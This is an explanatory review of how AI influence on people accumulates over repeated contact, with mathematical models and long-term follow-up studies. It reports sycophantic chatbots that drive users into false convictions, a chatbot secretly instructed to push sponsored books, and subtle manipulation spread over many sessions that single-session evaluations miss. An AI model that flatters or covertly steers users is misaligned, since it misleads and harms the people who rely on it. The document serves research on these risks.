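# Measuring how AI influence on people builds up over weeks and months of contact

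## What cumulative influence means and why one conversation may not reveal it

Talking with an artificial intelligence (AI) system such as ChatGPT sometimes changes what people think, what they buy or which advice they follow. Researchers have run many experiments on this influence, but most consist of one short conversation between a volunteer and a chatbot the volunteer has never used before. In ordinary use, many people return to the same system for months, and it may store information about them from earlier conversations. Cumulative influence is the effect of such a history of contact on a person's beliefs, choices or habits, compared with another history, such as no contact at all.

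Histories of repeated contact with AI are now common. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they used chatbots and 24% said they did so daily. Some of this use is personal, as 20% of adults had sought medical advice from a chatbot, 10% emotional support and 4% companionship. About 3% used Character.AI, a companion app (a product designed for ongoing social or romantic conversation with an AI character).

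The systems also increasingly have memory, meaning information from earlier conversations that the AI can use in later ones. Memory is one form of personalisation, the tailoring of a system to its user. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) described the "Dots" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time.

Compare this with a typical experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, paid US e-book readers $2 for a session that took about 11 minutes. Each person chose one book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". The study was a randomised trial: chance decided which version of the shop a person saw, so the groups should have differed, on average, in nothing else. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles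 at the top. It served as a control group, which shows what happens without the treatment under study. Another group talked to a chatbot that had instructions to steer them towards the sponsored titles. In the search group 22.4% picked a sponsored book, and in the chatbot group 61.2% did. The gap is 38.8 percentage points, which is one percentage subtracted from the other. (As a ratio, the rate nearly tripled.)

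That is a large effect, and random assignment makes it hard to explain away, but it is an effect on one choice made straight after one conversation. Salvi and colleagues warned that repeated shopping sessions could strengthen the effect as trust builds, or could breed scepticism. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, raised the same worry about the field as a whole. One-off studies underestimate an assistant's influence if regular users come to trust it, and overestimate that influence if users learn to recognise when the assistant is unreliable. One-off studies alone cannot show which error is larger, however many people take part.

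### Which outcomes count as influence

Most experiments on persuasion by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude, measured by surveys just before and just after a conversation. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) contrasts this with the broader definition used by communication researchers, who also count changes in behaviour, lasting changes in belief and changes in where people look for information.

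The broader sense of influence is more useful when contact lasts for months. An AI could change a person's opinions, how often they follow its advice, or whether they first ask a friend, a doctor or a chatbot. It could also change what they believe about AI, which is easy to miss. Wardle and colleagues reread the transcripts of an experiment in which a chatbot called DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and some argued that liberals program all chatbots. A survey about the conspiracy theory would show no change in such participants, even though they may have left the study more distrustful of the next chatbot they used.

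None of these changes is harmful in itself. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that advice is supposed to change what people think or do. Repetition can also help people learn. Anyone who calls an influence harmful has to say which outcome is bad and why.

Because studies record outcomes on different scales, researchers often convert their results into an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and the AI group ends up 5 points above the control group, d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. With a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would give a d of 0.5, so comparing d between very uniform and very mixed samples requires some care.

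### A formal definition

Divide a person's contact with an AI into T periods, say weeks. Write a1 for the contact in the first week, a2 for the second and so on up to aT, with 0 for a week without any. Let Y(a1, ..., aT) be the person's outcome at the end, perhaps a rating of some policy, if contact followed that course. Let Y(0, ..., 0) be the outcome that the same person would have had on the same date without any contact. Then:

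cumulative influence = average of [ Y(a1, a2, ..., aT) − Y(0, 0, ..., 0) ]

The formula uses an average because nobody lives through both histories. Researchers can only assign people at random to one history or the other and compare the two groups' averages. Comparing one group with its own starting point would not isolate the effect of contact, because over several months opinions also change with the news and with people's own lives. However, an average can hide effects that cancel out. If contact raises half the ratings by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10, the formula gives zero. This concern is realistic, since Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no difference for the rest.

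In a single-session experiment, each person uses an AI once, and researchers measure people just before and after the session or compare them with a control group. In the notation above, the experiment estimates the average of Y(a1) − Y(0), with Y measured soon after a1. It leaves out the later contacts, a2 to aT, and the time in which the effect of a1 might fade.

Because about half of US adults already use chatbots, a "no contact" group usually consists of people without access to the AI under study, some of whom use another one at home. The definition also allows other comparisons, such as eight weeks with a flattering chatbot against eight weeks with a neutral one. Such a trial isolates the effect of flattery but does not measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

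Researchers follow outcomes over time with a panel, a group of people they measure repeatedly. Each round of measurement is called a wave. *Talk2AI* (2026), for example, is a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI systems and 770 Italian adults over four waves.

### Persistence, accumulation and susceptibility

Cumulative influence can arise in different ways, and an invented user, Nadia, helps distinguish them. Her city is debating a charge for driving into the centre. She rates the idea 40 out of 100, and for simplicity we assume her rating would stay at 40 if she never discussed it with an AI.

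Persistence is the share of an effect still present when researchers measure people again later, without further contact. In week one she asks an assistant about the charge. The answers favour it, and her rating rises from 40 to 50. She does not bring up the subject again, and by week eight her rating is 42. Two of the ten points remain, so persistence is 20%. Researchers need only a single-session trial and a later survey of both groups to estimate it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used this design, with new ratings from 2,782 people a median of 10 months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, a persistence of about 15%.

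Now suppose Nadia asks about the charge every week, gets similar arguments each time, and ends week eight at 58. Accumulation is the growth of an effect because of repeated contact. To measure it, we should compare her with someone like her who has a single conversation, in week eight, and goes from 40 to 50. Repetition has then added 8 points. Comparing her 58 with the 42 in the first story would overstate accumulation, because part of that gap exists only because her latest conversation is recent. A trial of accumulation therefore needs one group with eight sessions, one group with a single session in the final week and a control group, all measured at the same time.

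In a different version, Nadia spends seven weeks on recipes, work emails and a quarrel with her sister, and first asks about the charge in week eight. Susceptibility is how far a given persuasion attempt moves a person. If arguments that would have moved her 10 points in week one now move her 15, her susceptibility has risen by 5 points. It could also have fallen. Researchers can test for a change using four groups. They randomly assign half of the participants to seven weeks of everyday use and the other half to none. In week eight they randomly split each half again, and give one part the persuasion attempt and the other a conversation about something unrelated. The change in susceptibility is the effect of the attempt among the regular users minus its effect among the newcomers.

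The distinction matters because the same total can have different causes. Nadia's 8 extra points from weekly repetition could be the remaining effect of earlier conversations, or she could have become more willing to accept whatever the assistant told her. A study that only repeats the persuasion cannot separate the two. Cumulative influence can also be large even if each effect fades quickly, because a person who returns every few days may renew the effect before it wears off. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a survey experiment, is typical in not establishing whether its shifts in belief would last or whether repeated exposure would gradually add to them.

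### What a single session leaves out

Participants in an experiment talk to the AI because researchers told them to (assigned use). At home, people decide for themselves (chosen use), and those who find a chatbot irritating soon stop. The people who continue for months may therefore be the more receptive ones. Their later contact also depends on their earlier contact. Li and colleagues draw here on media research about "reinforcing spirals", in which what people see changes their interests and so changes what they look for next. An assistant's reply in week one may likewise shape the person's question in week two. In the notation above, a2 is partly a result of a1, so a study that ends after a1 cannot detect this effect.

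The effects of AI use are harder to study when people choose how much to use it, because something else can affect both their use and the outcome. This is called confounding. For example, loneliness might lead a person to talk to a companion app every night and also to feel worse by the end of the month, even if the app had no effect.

A single conversation also lacks a shared history. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the replies could make other readings of the disagreement harder to consider. The risk here is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm what the user thinks or does whether or not that is warranted. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more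 effortful and less satisfying* (2026), earlier research had tested the influence of sycophancy on users only in single interactions. Memory could increase the risk, since it can carry mistaken assumptions about the user from one week to the next along with useful preferences.

People's trust in a system can also grow or shrink as they use it. OpenAI has claimed, in a blog post reported by CTV News, that people use AI "more deeply" as they gain confidence in it. But in experiments by Jones and colleagues, with five conversations per person, reliance on the AI tended to be high from the start and fell when participants saw evidence that the advice was wrong. Feelings of closeness may develop differently. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised AI, sustained exposure did more than personalisation to make people feel close to the system and think it competent. Whether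 closeness then makes people easier to persuade is a separate question that calls for the four-group design.

The same study found that seeking advice from an AI can affect people's stated willingness to seek it from other people. If a chatbot gradually replaces a friend or doctor, the user also loses the objections that person would have raised. Eleven minutes in an online study are unlikely to change whom anyone goes to for advice.

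All these omissions could hide influence, but a single session can also exaggerate it. Paid volunteers attend to arguments they might ignore at home, and they answer the survey before anyone has contradicted the chatbot. Novelty can fade too, as it did in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI. Such models act as if they want a bond with the user by expressing warmth, claiming feelings and disclosing things about themselves.

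The main difficulty with longer studies is attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main limitations of long controlled trials. Differential attrition, in which the groups lose different numbers or kinds of people, can undo the balance that random assignment created.

Risk assessors mostly test AI systems for manipulation that is visible within one session, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that subtler persuasion, spread over many sessions, is harder to detect. Li and colleagues call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect", and they warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its replies contained nothing unacceptable. For example, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested AI influence in finance, public policy and health,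 but left mental health, companionship and romance to future work, where people are perhaps most likely to build up a long history with one system.

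## Models of how influence could grow, level off or fade

If one conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, fifty conversations could move it by 500 points, move it by 17 or have no lasting effect. The total depends on how fast effects fade, whether trust grows and what else the person hears. Simple models make assumptions about these factors explicit. Researchers have fitted hardly any of these models to data from months of ordinary use, so for now they are mainly useful for deciding what a long study should measure.

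### Carry-over from one session to the next

In the simplest model, every session adds the same shift, s, and a fraction r of the existing effect survives until the next session. The effect is s after one session, s + rs after two, s + rs + r²s after three, and so on:

total after n sessions = s(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total approaches s / (1 − r). At that level, each session adds exactly what the person loses before the next one.

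Nadia is the invented user whose city is debating a driving charge. Suppose each conversation moves her 10 points and 40% of any effect remains after a month. If she has one conversation a month, the effect is 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off near 17. Nearly all the accumulation happens in the first three months.

To model weekly conversations, we need to know how much of an effect survives a week, which depends on the shape of the decay. Under exponential decay, an effect loses the same proportion in every equal stretch of time, so if 40% survives 30 days, about 81% survives 7 days. The total effect of weekly conversations then levels off near 52 points, which would take Nadia from 40 to 92 on a 100-point scale. With daily conversations, the total would level off above 300 points, which is impossible on that scale.

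The problem is most likely that s is constant. Arguments repeat, so a fifth conversation about the charge contains little that is new, and people may become harder to persuade as they settle on a view. If the arguments can instead move Nadia by at most 25 points, and each session closes 40% of the remaining distance, the first session still adds 10 points, but the effect of weekly sessions levels off at about 19 points.

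One session plus one follow-up survey cannot tell these cases apart. Imagine that a study finds an effect of 10 points on the day and 4 points a month later. With exponential decay and a constant shift, eight weekly sessions would produce about 43 points, and with the 25-point ceiling about 19. If each conversation only refreshed the same arguments and brought the effect back to 10, eight sessions would produce 10. Or perhaps 6 of the 10 points vanish within days and the other 4 are permanent. Eight sessions would then produce 38 points, and the total would go on rising by 4 a week. All four accounts fit the study's two measurements perfectly. (The 15% that remained in the ten-month follow-up mentioned earlier is similarly compatible with a steady loss of about 17% a month or with a quick drop to a permanent remainder.)

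*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this type to the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions. In the model, each message adds some influence, which then decays exponentially. Influence builds up when the effect of one message lasts longer than the gap before the next message. The paper measures decay in conversational turns, so its estimates can't be used to work out how much influence remains after a week or a month.

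### Adding trust

The carry-over model leaves Nadia's trust in the assistant fixed. Suppose instead that trust makes advice more effective, and that advice which seems to work raises trust. Let x(n) be the effect on her opinion after session n, and u(n) the rise in her trust since the start, both in points:

x(n+1) = r·x(n) + s + a·u(n)

u(n+1) = q·u(n) + b·x(n)

Here a is the extra shift from each point of added trust, and q is the share of added trust that survives to the next session. The trust she gains for each point she has moved towards the assistant's view is b, since advice she now agrees with seems good to her.

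The system settles if ab is smaller than (1 − r)(1 − q), and the effect on opinion then approaches s(1 − q) / ((1 − r)(1 − q) − ab). If ab is larger, the feedback between opinion and trust is stronger than the fading of both, and the system grows without limit.

With monthly sessions, let r be 0.4 as before, q 0.8 and a 0.4. The tipping point is then b = 0.3. If b is 0.15, the effect levels off near 33 points, twice the level without trust feedback. If b is 0.4, the effect keeps growing, eventually by about 5% a month, until it reaches a limit that the equations leave out, such as the end of the rating scale. After three sessions, the effect is 15.6 points without feedback, 16.2 with b at 0.15 and 17.2 with b at 0.4, so a three-month trial would need a very large sample to distinguish the three cases. After six sessions, the effects are 16.6, 20.3 and 27.2 points.

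Trust could also make people use an assistant more often. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant earns trust by closely matching its user's preferences. In this trap, trust leads to heavier use, and heavier use gives the assistant more influence, which ties the user to the preferences the assistant learned earlier. In the carry-over model, changing only the frequency of sessions, from monthly to weekly, raised the limit from 17 points to 52.

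*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a comparable threshold for one AI and many users. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, giving them a weight λ1. The users give the AI's beliefs a weight λ2, without realising that these partly derive from their own. Everyone's estimates converge on the truth if the number of users times λ1 times λ2 is at most 1, and on something false if it is above 1. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With a single user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other's belief more than its own. This makes the result more worrying for whole populations than for one person and one chatbot.

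Behaviour may change gradually even when a model's equations contain a tipping point. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who learn the truth about an AI's answers only when they check them, and who otherwise get an over-optimistic impression. Seeing peers accept answers unchecked also makes them less likely to check. This peer effect was strong enough to meet a necessary condition for sudden tipping, yet reliance rose smoothly, partly because the simulated people differed from one another.

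The strength of trust feedback, parameter b, probably depends on whether people can check the advice they get. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the right answer after each conversation went on to accept advice from a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. For participants who were not told the right answer, the figures were 38% and 48%. People often cannot check advice on careers or relationships.

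Trust may also have limited room to grow. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of writing with AI help, found that trust rose by about 0.11 points per turn on a 7-point scale, but mostly among people who began with low trust. This looks more like trust approaching a ceiling than growing without limit. Some models build in a ceiling. In a simulation in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), next-round trust is 0.6 times current trust plus 0.4 times the AI's confidence. If trust starts at 0.2 and the AI's confidence stays at 0.9, trust rises to 0.48, 0.65 and 0.75 over the first three rounds and eventually settles at 0.9. Trust cannot grow without limit under this rule, but it follows the AI's confidence whether or not the AI is right. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes equations that let trust respond differently to good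 and bad performance, so that a failure could lower trust more than a success raises it.

All these equations describe smooth change, but individuals may not change smoothly. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then rated how accurate they expected it to be in future. In 67.3% of trials, the rating did not change. Some of those people may have changed their minds too slightly to move a slider, but a smooth average curve can come from people whose ratings mostly stay flat and occasionally jump.

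### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

It is tempting to think that only careless people would get caught in such loops. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea with a simulated user who is Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. In their example she wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is true in the simulation, or dangerous. She starts at 50% for each, and every round of conversation has four steps:

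1. She voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability π the chatbot is sycophantic, and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two real pieces at random.
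4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the report was an honest random pick.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds of danger by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), so one report of danger takes her from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice the fear, and a sycophantic chatbot will confirm whatever she voices. If π is 0.8, the chance that the next report points to danger is 0.8 times her belief in danger, plus 0.08. That chance exceeds one half when her belief exceeds 52.5%, so a single misleading report can make the next one more likely to point to danger than to safety. Once she has received twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure of the danger, even though the chatbot's rule isn't designed to convince her of either view.

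Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the reports contain no information and the user's first stated opinion settles the outcome. They also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Fewer users became sure of the falsehood with this chatbot at every level of π above zero, so invention alone does not explain the spiral. For comparison, they cite measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% in leading models.

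They then tried two remedies. The first restricted the chatbot to true evidence, but the chatbot could still choose which of two true pieces to report. When the user voices her fear, at least one of the two points to danger 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. False convictions became rarer but still increased with π.

Warning the user also helped. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π along with the safety of vaccines. False convictions became much rarer, but stayed significantly above the impartial rate for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. With both remedies, the rate of false convictions was still above the impartial rate from π = 0.2 upwards. For an informed user, a chatbot limited to true evidence was more misleading than one that could invent it.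 Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect.

The case of the informed user largely addresses the objection that the uninformed user is not ideal because she is wrong about her source. A more serious limitation for our purposes is that neither user talks to anyone else or forgets anything. In the carry-over model's terms, r is 1, so a report from round 3 still counts in full in round 100. This is reasonable for one very long conversation but doubtful for contact spread over months.

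Batista and Griffiths (2026) derived a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis, each user becomes surer of her first guess, while the average belief across many users stays the same. They tested this on 557 people who had to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. Of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. The ordinary chatbot still inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how the effect develops over weeks.

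Other models give the spiral a threshold. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) defines the strength of the loop as the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. For a user with no initial leaning, belief returns to undecided if the loop is weak. Above a critical strength, it settles into one of two entrenched states, one of them false. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, with copies of GPT-4o-mini playing both user and chatbot, and found that paranoia on either side increased it on the other. It is unknown how closely a language model playing a worried employee resembles a real one.

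### Path dependence and self-disclosure

The models so far mostly assume that the user keeps returning to the AI. Path dependence is the influence of earlier choices on later ones, in this case choices about whom to turn to for advice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that this process often starts by accident. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is, and gets a kind reply late at night when her friends are asleep. She now thinks better of chatbots as confidants and turns to one sooner next time. Each time she does, she misses a chance to find out how a friend would have responded.

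Cumulative influence could grow even if no single conversation became more persuasive, because people would talk to AI more often and hear fewer competing voices. The most direct evidence Shi and colleagues cite is a 28-day trial in which participants' preferred confidants shifted from humans towards AI. But the researchers who ran the trial assigned those conversations. Path dependence in the strict sense would require that people who happened to have a better first experience still chose differently from others long afterwards.

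Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes how a bond might deepen once contact is regular. People begin with safe topics and, if the exchange is rewarding, gradually open up about more subjects and more intimate ones, usually at about the same pace as each other. Shi and colleagues make a similar comparison with coworkers who become friends. With a chatbot, disclosure carries less risk of embarrassment, and memory lets it build up across conversations. A relationship-seeking model also produces disclosures of its own, though they don't describe a real life.

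On this theory, closeness should build over many sessions, whereas people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on advice from the first conversation. The theory does not imply that closeness makes people easier to persuade. Dohnány and colleagues found limited direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike has this effect. They cite a study in which perceived intelligence predicted changes in belief better than perceived consciousness did.

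### Habituation, resistance and contrary information

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. If each weekly session in the carry-over model moves Nadia only 80% as far as the one before, the effect peaks at about 21 points in week five and falls to 17 by week eight, even though she never misses a session. Unless something renews the arguments, the effect eventually fades to almost nothing.

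People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable or pushy and start to discount its advice. When Jones and colleagues gave participants the right answers, a consistently wrong chatbot's success rate in changing minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. But it rose to 61% in the fifth, which was about a question participants had been unsure of.

Contrary information comes from friends, news and experience. In the model of Ghosh and colleagues, strong outside evidence can push a person out of an entrenched false belief, unless the chatbot selects that evidence to please them. In the carry-over model, contrary information is part of why r is below 1, since some of what looks like forgetting may be caused by other people's counterarguments. A user who withdraws from those people would therefore keep more of each effect. If Nadia's monthly survival rate rose from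 40% to 60%, her limit would rise from 17 points to 25, even if the assistant told her the same things.

### What each model predicts

Several of these models produce a curve of average opinion that rises and then flattens, so average opinion over time cannot distinguish them all. Researchers can better tell them apart by also measuring trust and choice of adviser, following individuals, and continuing to measure after contact stops.

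| Model | Expected pattern | Measurement that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Fast early growth, then a plateau that is higher with more frequent sessions | Random assignment to weekly or monthly sessions, with several follow-ups after the last one |
| Trust feedback | Growth continues after carry-over alone would have levelled off, and trust rises with it | A persuasion attempt on a new topic, which should work better than it does on newcomers |
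| Bayesian spiralling | Undecided people split into confident, opposed groups, while the average may move little | Each person's confidence, compared with the first opinion they voiced |
| Path dependence | Small early differences grow into lasting differences in whom people ask | A randomly varied first experience, followed by free choice |
| Gradual self-disclosure | Topics become more personal and closeness increases over many sessions | Ratings of closeness alongside the content of conversations |
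| Habituation | The effect peaks and declines despite continued contact | New arguments, which should restore it |
| Resistance | The effect drops, or even reverses, after people notice errors or pressure | Trust before and after a known error |
| Contrary information | The effect fades faster in people who hear other views | Random exposure to opposing arguments between sessions |

These processes can also hide one another. If Nadia's trust in the assistant grows while its arguments become familiar and less persuasive, her opinion of the charge may not change for weeks. Her greater susceptibility would show only when the assistant raised a subject that was new to her.

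## Single conversations measured again weeks later

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used conversations with an AI to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, then measured how much of the effect remained two months later. More recent studies have followed up on conversations about policy opinions, election candidates, donations and personal advice, after delays of up to ten months. In the largest political studies, most of the effect on opinions had disappeared after a month or more, but some usually remained.

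### One month after a political conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, asked UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then tried to persuade them to agree, except in a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Persuasive conversations across the project lasted 9 minutes on average. Participants gave new ratings straight afterwards and again one month later. The researchers calculated the immediate and one-month effects from people who answered both surveys, so that a change in who took part could not be mistaken for a change in opinion.

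Conversations about ten selected issues had an immediate effect of 8.8 points, and 3.2 points (36%) remained after a month. In a second set of conversations, on a much wider range of issues, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8, so 42% remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message's effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0 after a month. Conversation was at first about 3 points more persuasive than the message, but a month later the two were almost equal. (The 95% confidence interval for the drop in conversation's lead, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.5 to 5.2 points.) The message had higher persistence than conversation, 50% against 36%, but left people no more persuaded. Persistence depends on the size of the first effect as well as on what remains, so it can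 mislead when read without the effects in points.

The widely quoted figure that about a third of an AI's effect persists comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In late summer 2024, the researchers asked more than 2,300 people in the US to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that could search the web and supported a randomly chosen candidate. The experiment had no neutral group, so its effect is the gap between people the AI pushed towards Harris and those it pushed towards Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump AI, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris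 after talking to the pro-Harris AI.

More than a month later, 84% of the participants answered a second survey. The researchers compared each person's change at that point with their change on the day of the conversation. The result was 0.34, meaning that people who had moved 10 points on the day were, on average, still 3.4 points from where they started. The figure fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't answer the second survey had gone back to their original view.

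I would not rely too heavily on the 0.34 estimate, because people also change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the AI's arguments. Some answer the first question carelessly, and some settle their own view while thinking about the election for six minutes. The calculation includes these changes too, and any that last raise the result. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, their method recovers the true persistence, but the simulated people's immediate changes come entirely from the conversation.

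Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem and gives a persistence of 26%, but that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, because the comparison is imprecise when little of the effect is left. The results for voting intentions show this imprecision. Straight after the conversation, the AI's support raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points and the share intending to vote for Trump by 2.2. At follow-up, the effects were 3.0 and 0.04 points. Chance is probably the main reason that the effect for Harris seemed to persist while the effect for Trump almost disappeared.

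*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, took the one-third figure as evidence that the initial shifts were not volatile. A quarter to a third is a reasonable best guess for the share of the effect that lasted, but the comparison of the two groups does not rule out that the effect on candidate preference had disappeared.

### Five to ten months later

Hackenburg also led *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which has the longest follow-up. Between October 2025 and May 2026, participants discussed UK policies with one of six AI models or with a human persuader. The human persuaders included online workers, elite debaters and professional canvassers, who raise money for charities. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

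In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and about 69% of the 4,055 people in the policy experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Only the AI's remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the confidence interval for the human effect, −1.1 to 1.9 points, includes a value as large as the AI's. The results therefore don't establish that AI persuasion keeps a larger share of its initial effect than human persuasion does.

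An effect that lasts for months also weakens a common objection to persuasion experiments, that participants give the answers researchers seem to want, because few people would remember those answers months later. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the slower human persuaders did, although the researchers had another reason to expect rapid fading. Older theories hold that opinions last less well when people adopt them without much scrutiny, and the AI's long, fast messages left little time for scrutiny.

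The follow-up results call for some caution because the researchers did not preregister the follow-up (publish their plan for it in advance) and because many participants took part in several sessions. The policy experiments contain about four conversations per person, but these were mostly about different issues, so the 1.9 points are still roughly the effect that remains from one conversation about one policy.

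A separate experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received a new £1 bonus and the same choice about 4.5 months later, neither effect was still detectable.

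These results don't show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on opinions. If the effect on donations had shrunk in the same proportion as the effect on opinions, about 3 of the AI's 21 pence would have remained. An effect that small would probably have gone undetected, because the original estimate already had a margin of error of nearly 5 pence in either direction and fewer people are available at a follow-up.

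### Actions that do not need to last

Persistence also means something different for an action than for an opinion. The second bonus tested whether people would give again, but the money they gave the first time stayed with the charity, whatever they thought of it by September. Similarly, if a chatbot changes someone's vote just before an election, the vote counts even if the person regrets it a week later.

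Few of these studies measured actions. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) had no direct measure of behaviour such as turnout or donations, as a referee pointed out in the peer review file. Its follow-up therefore covers stated preferences and intentions but not whether participants voted.

A single conversation can probably have the most lasting consequences when it involves personal advice. *Tailored to you* cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). If someone leaves a job on an AI's advice and soon forgets the arguments, a later survey of their opinions about careers might show no lasting effect, even though the conversation changed their life.

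People often ask for advice about something they already want to do, so their saying that they followed an AI's advice doesn't show that the AI caused the action. To measure that influence, researchers need to know how often similar people would have done the same thing without the advice. People also seem somewhat selective about which advice they follow. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

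### Why the surviving share varies

These studies differ most obviously in how long they waited before measuring again. About 40% of the effect remained after one month in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about 15% remained after a median of ten months in the later one. A constant rate of decay does not fit both figures. If an effect lost 60% of its remaining size every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. If it lost 17% a month, the steady rate considered earlier, about 83% would be left after one month, roughly twice the share measured in the one-month follow-up.

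The two studies suggest that much of the effect disappears within weeks, while the rest fades slowly. The comparison is rough because they used different models and instructions, but these differences would have to be enormous to explain the gap between 0.01% and 15%. The slow fading matters for cumulative influence because later conversations can add to what remains.

Measuring the same people several times shows better how an effect fades. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, did this with conversations about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. A GPT-3.5 chatbot used utilitarian arguments about overall benefits, deontological arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals or stories. All four approaches changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a detectable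 effect. But when the thesis combined all four approaches, the overall change was still present after eighteen weeks.

People may remember stories better than arguments about duties or benefits. But the other approaches may still have had effects that were too small to detect in each group alone. Combining the groups makes small effects easier to find, which could explain why the change was still detectable overall but not in most of the separate groups. To show that the effects of stories last longer, the thesis would need to detect a difference between stories and the other approaches, not just an effect for stories and none for the others.

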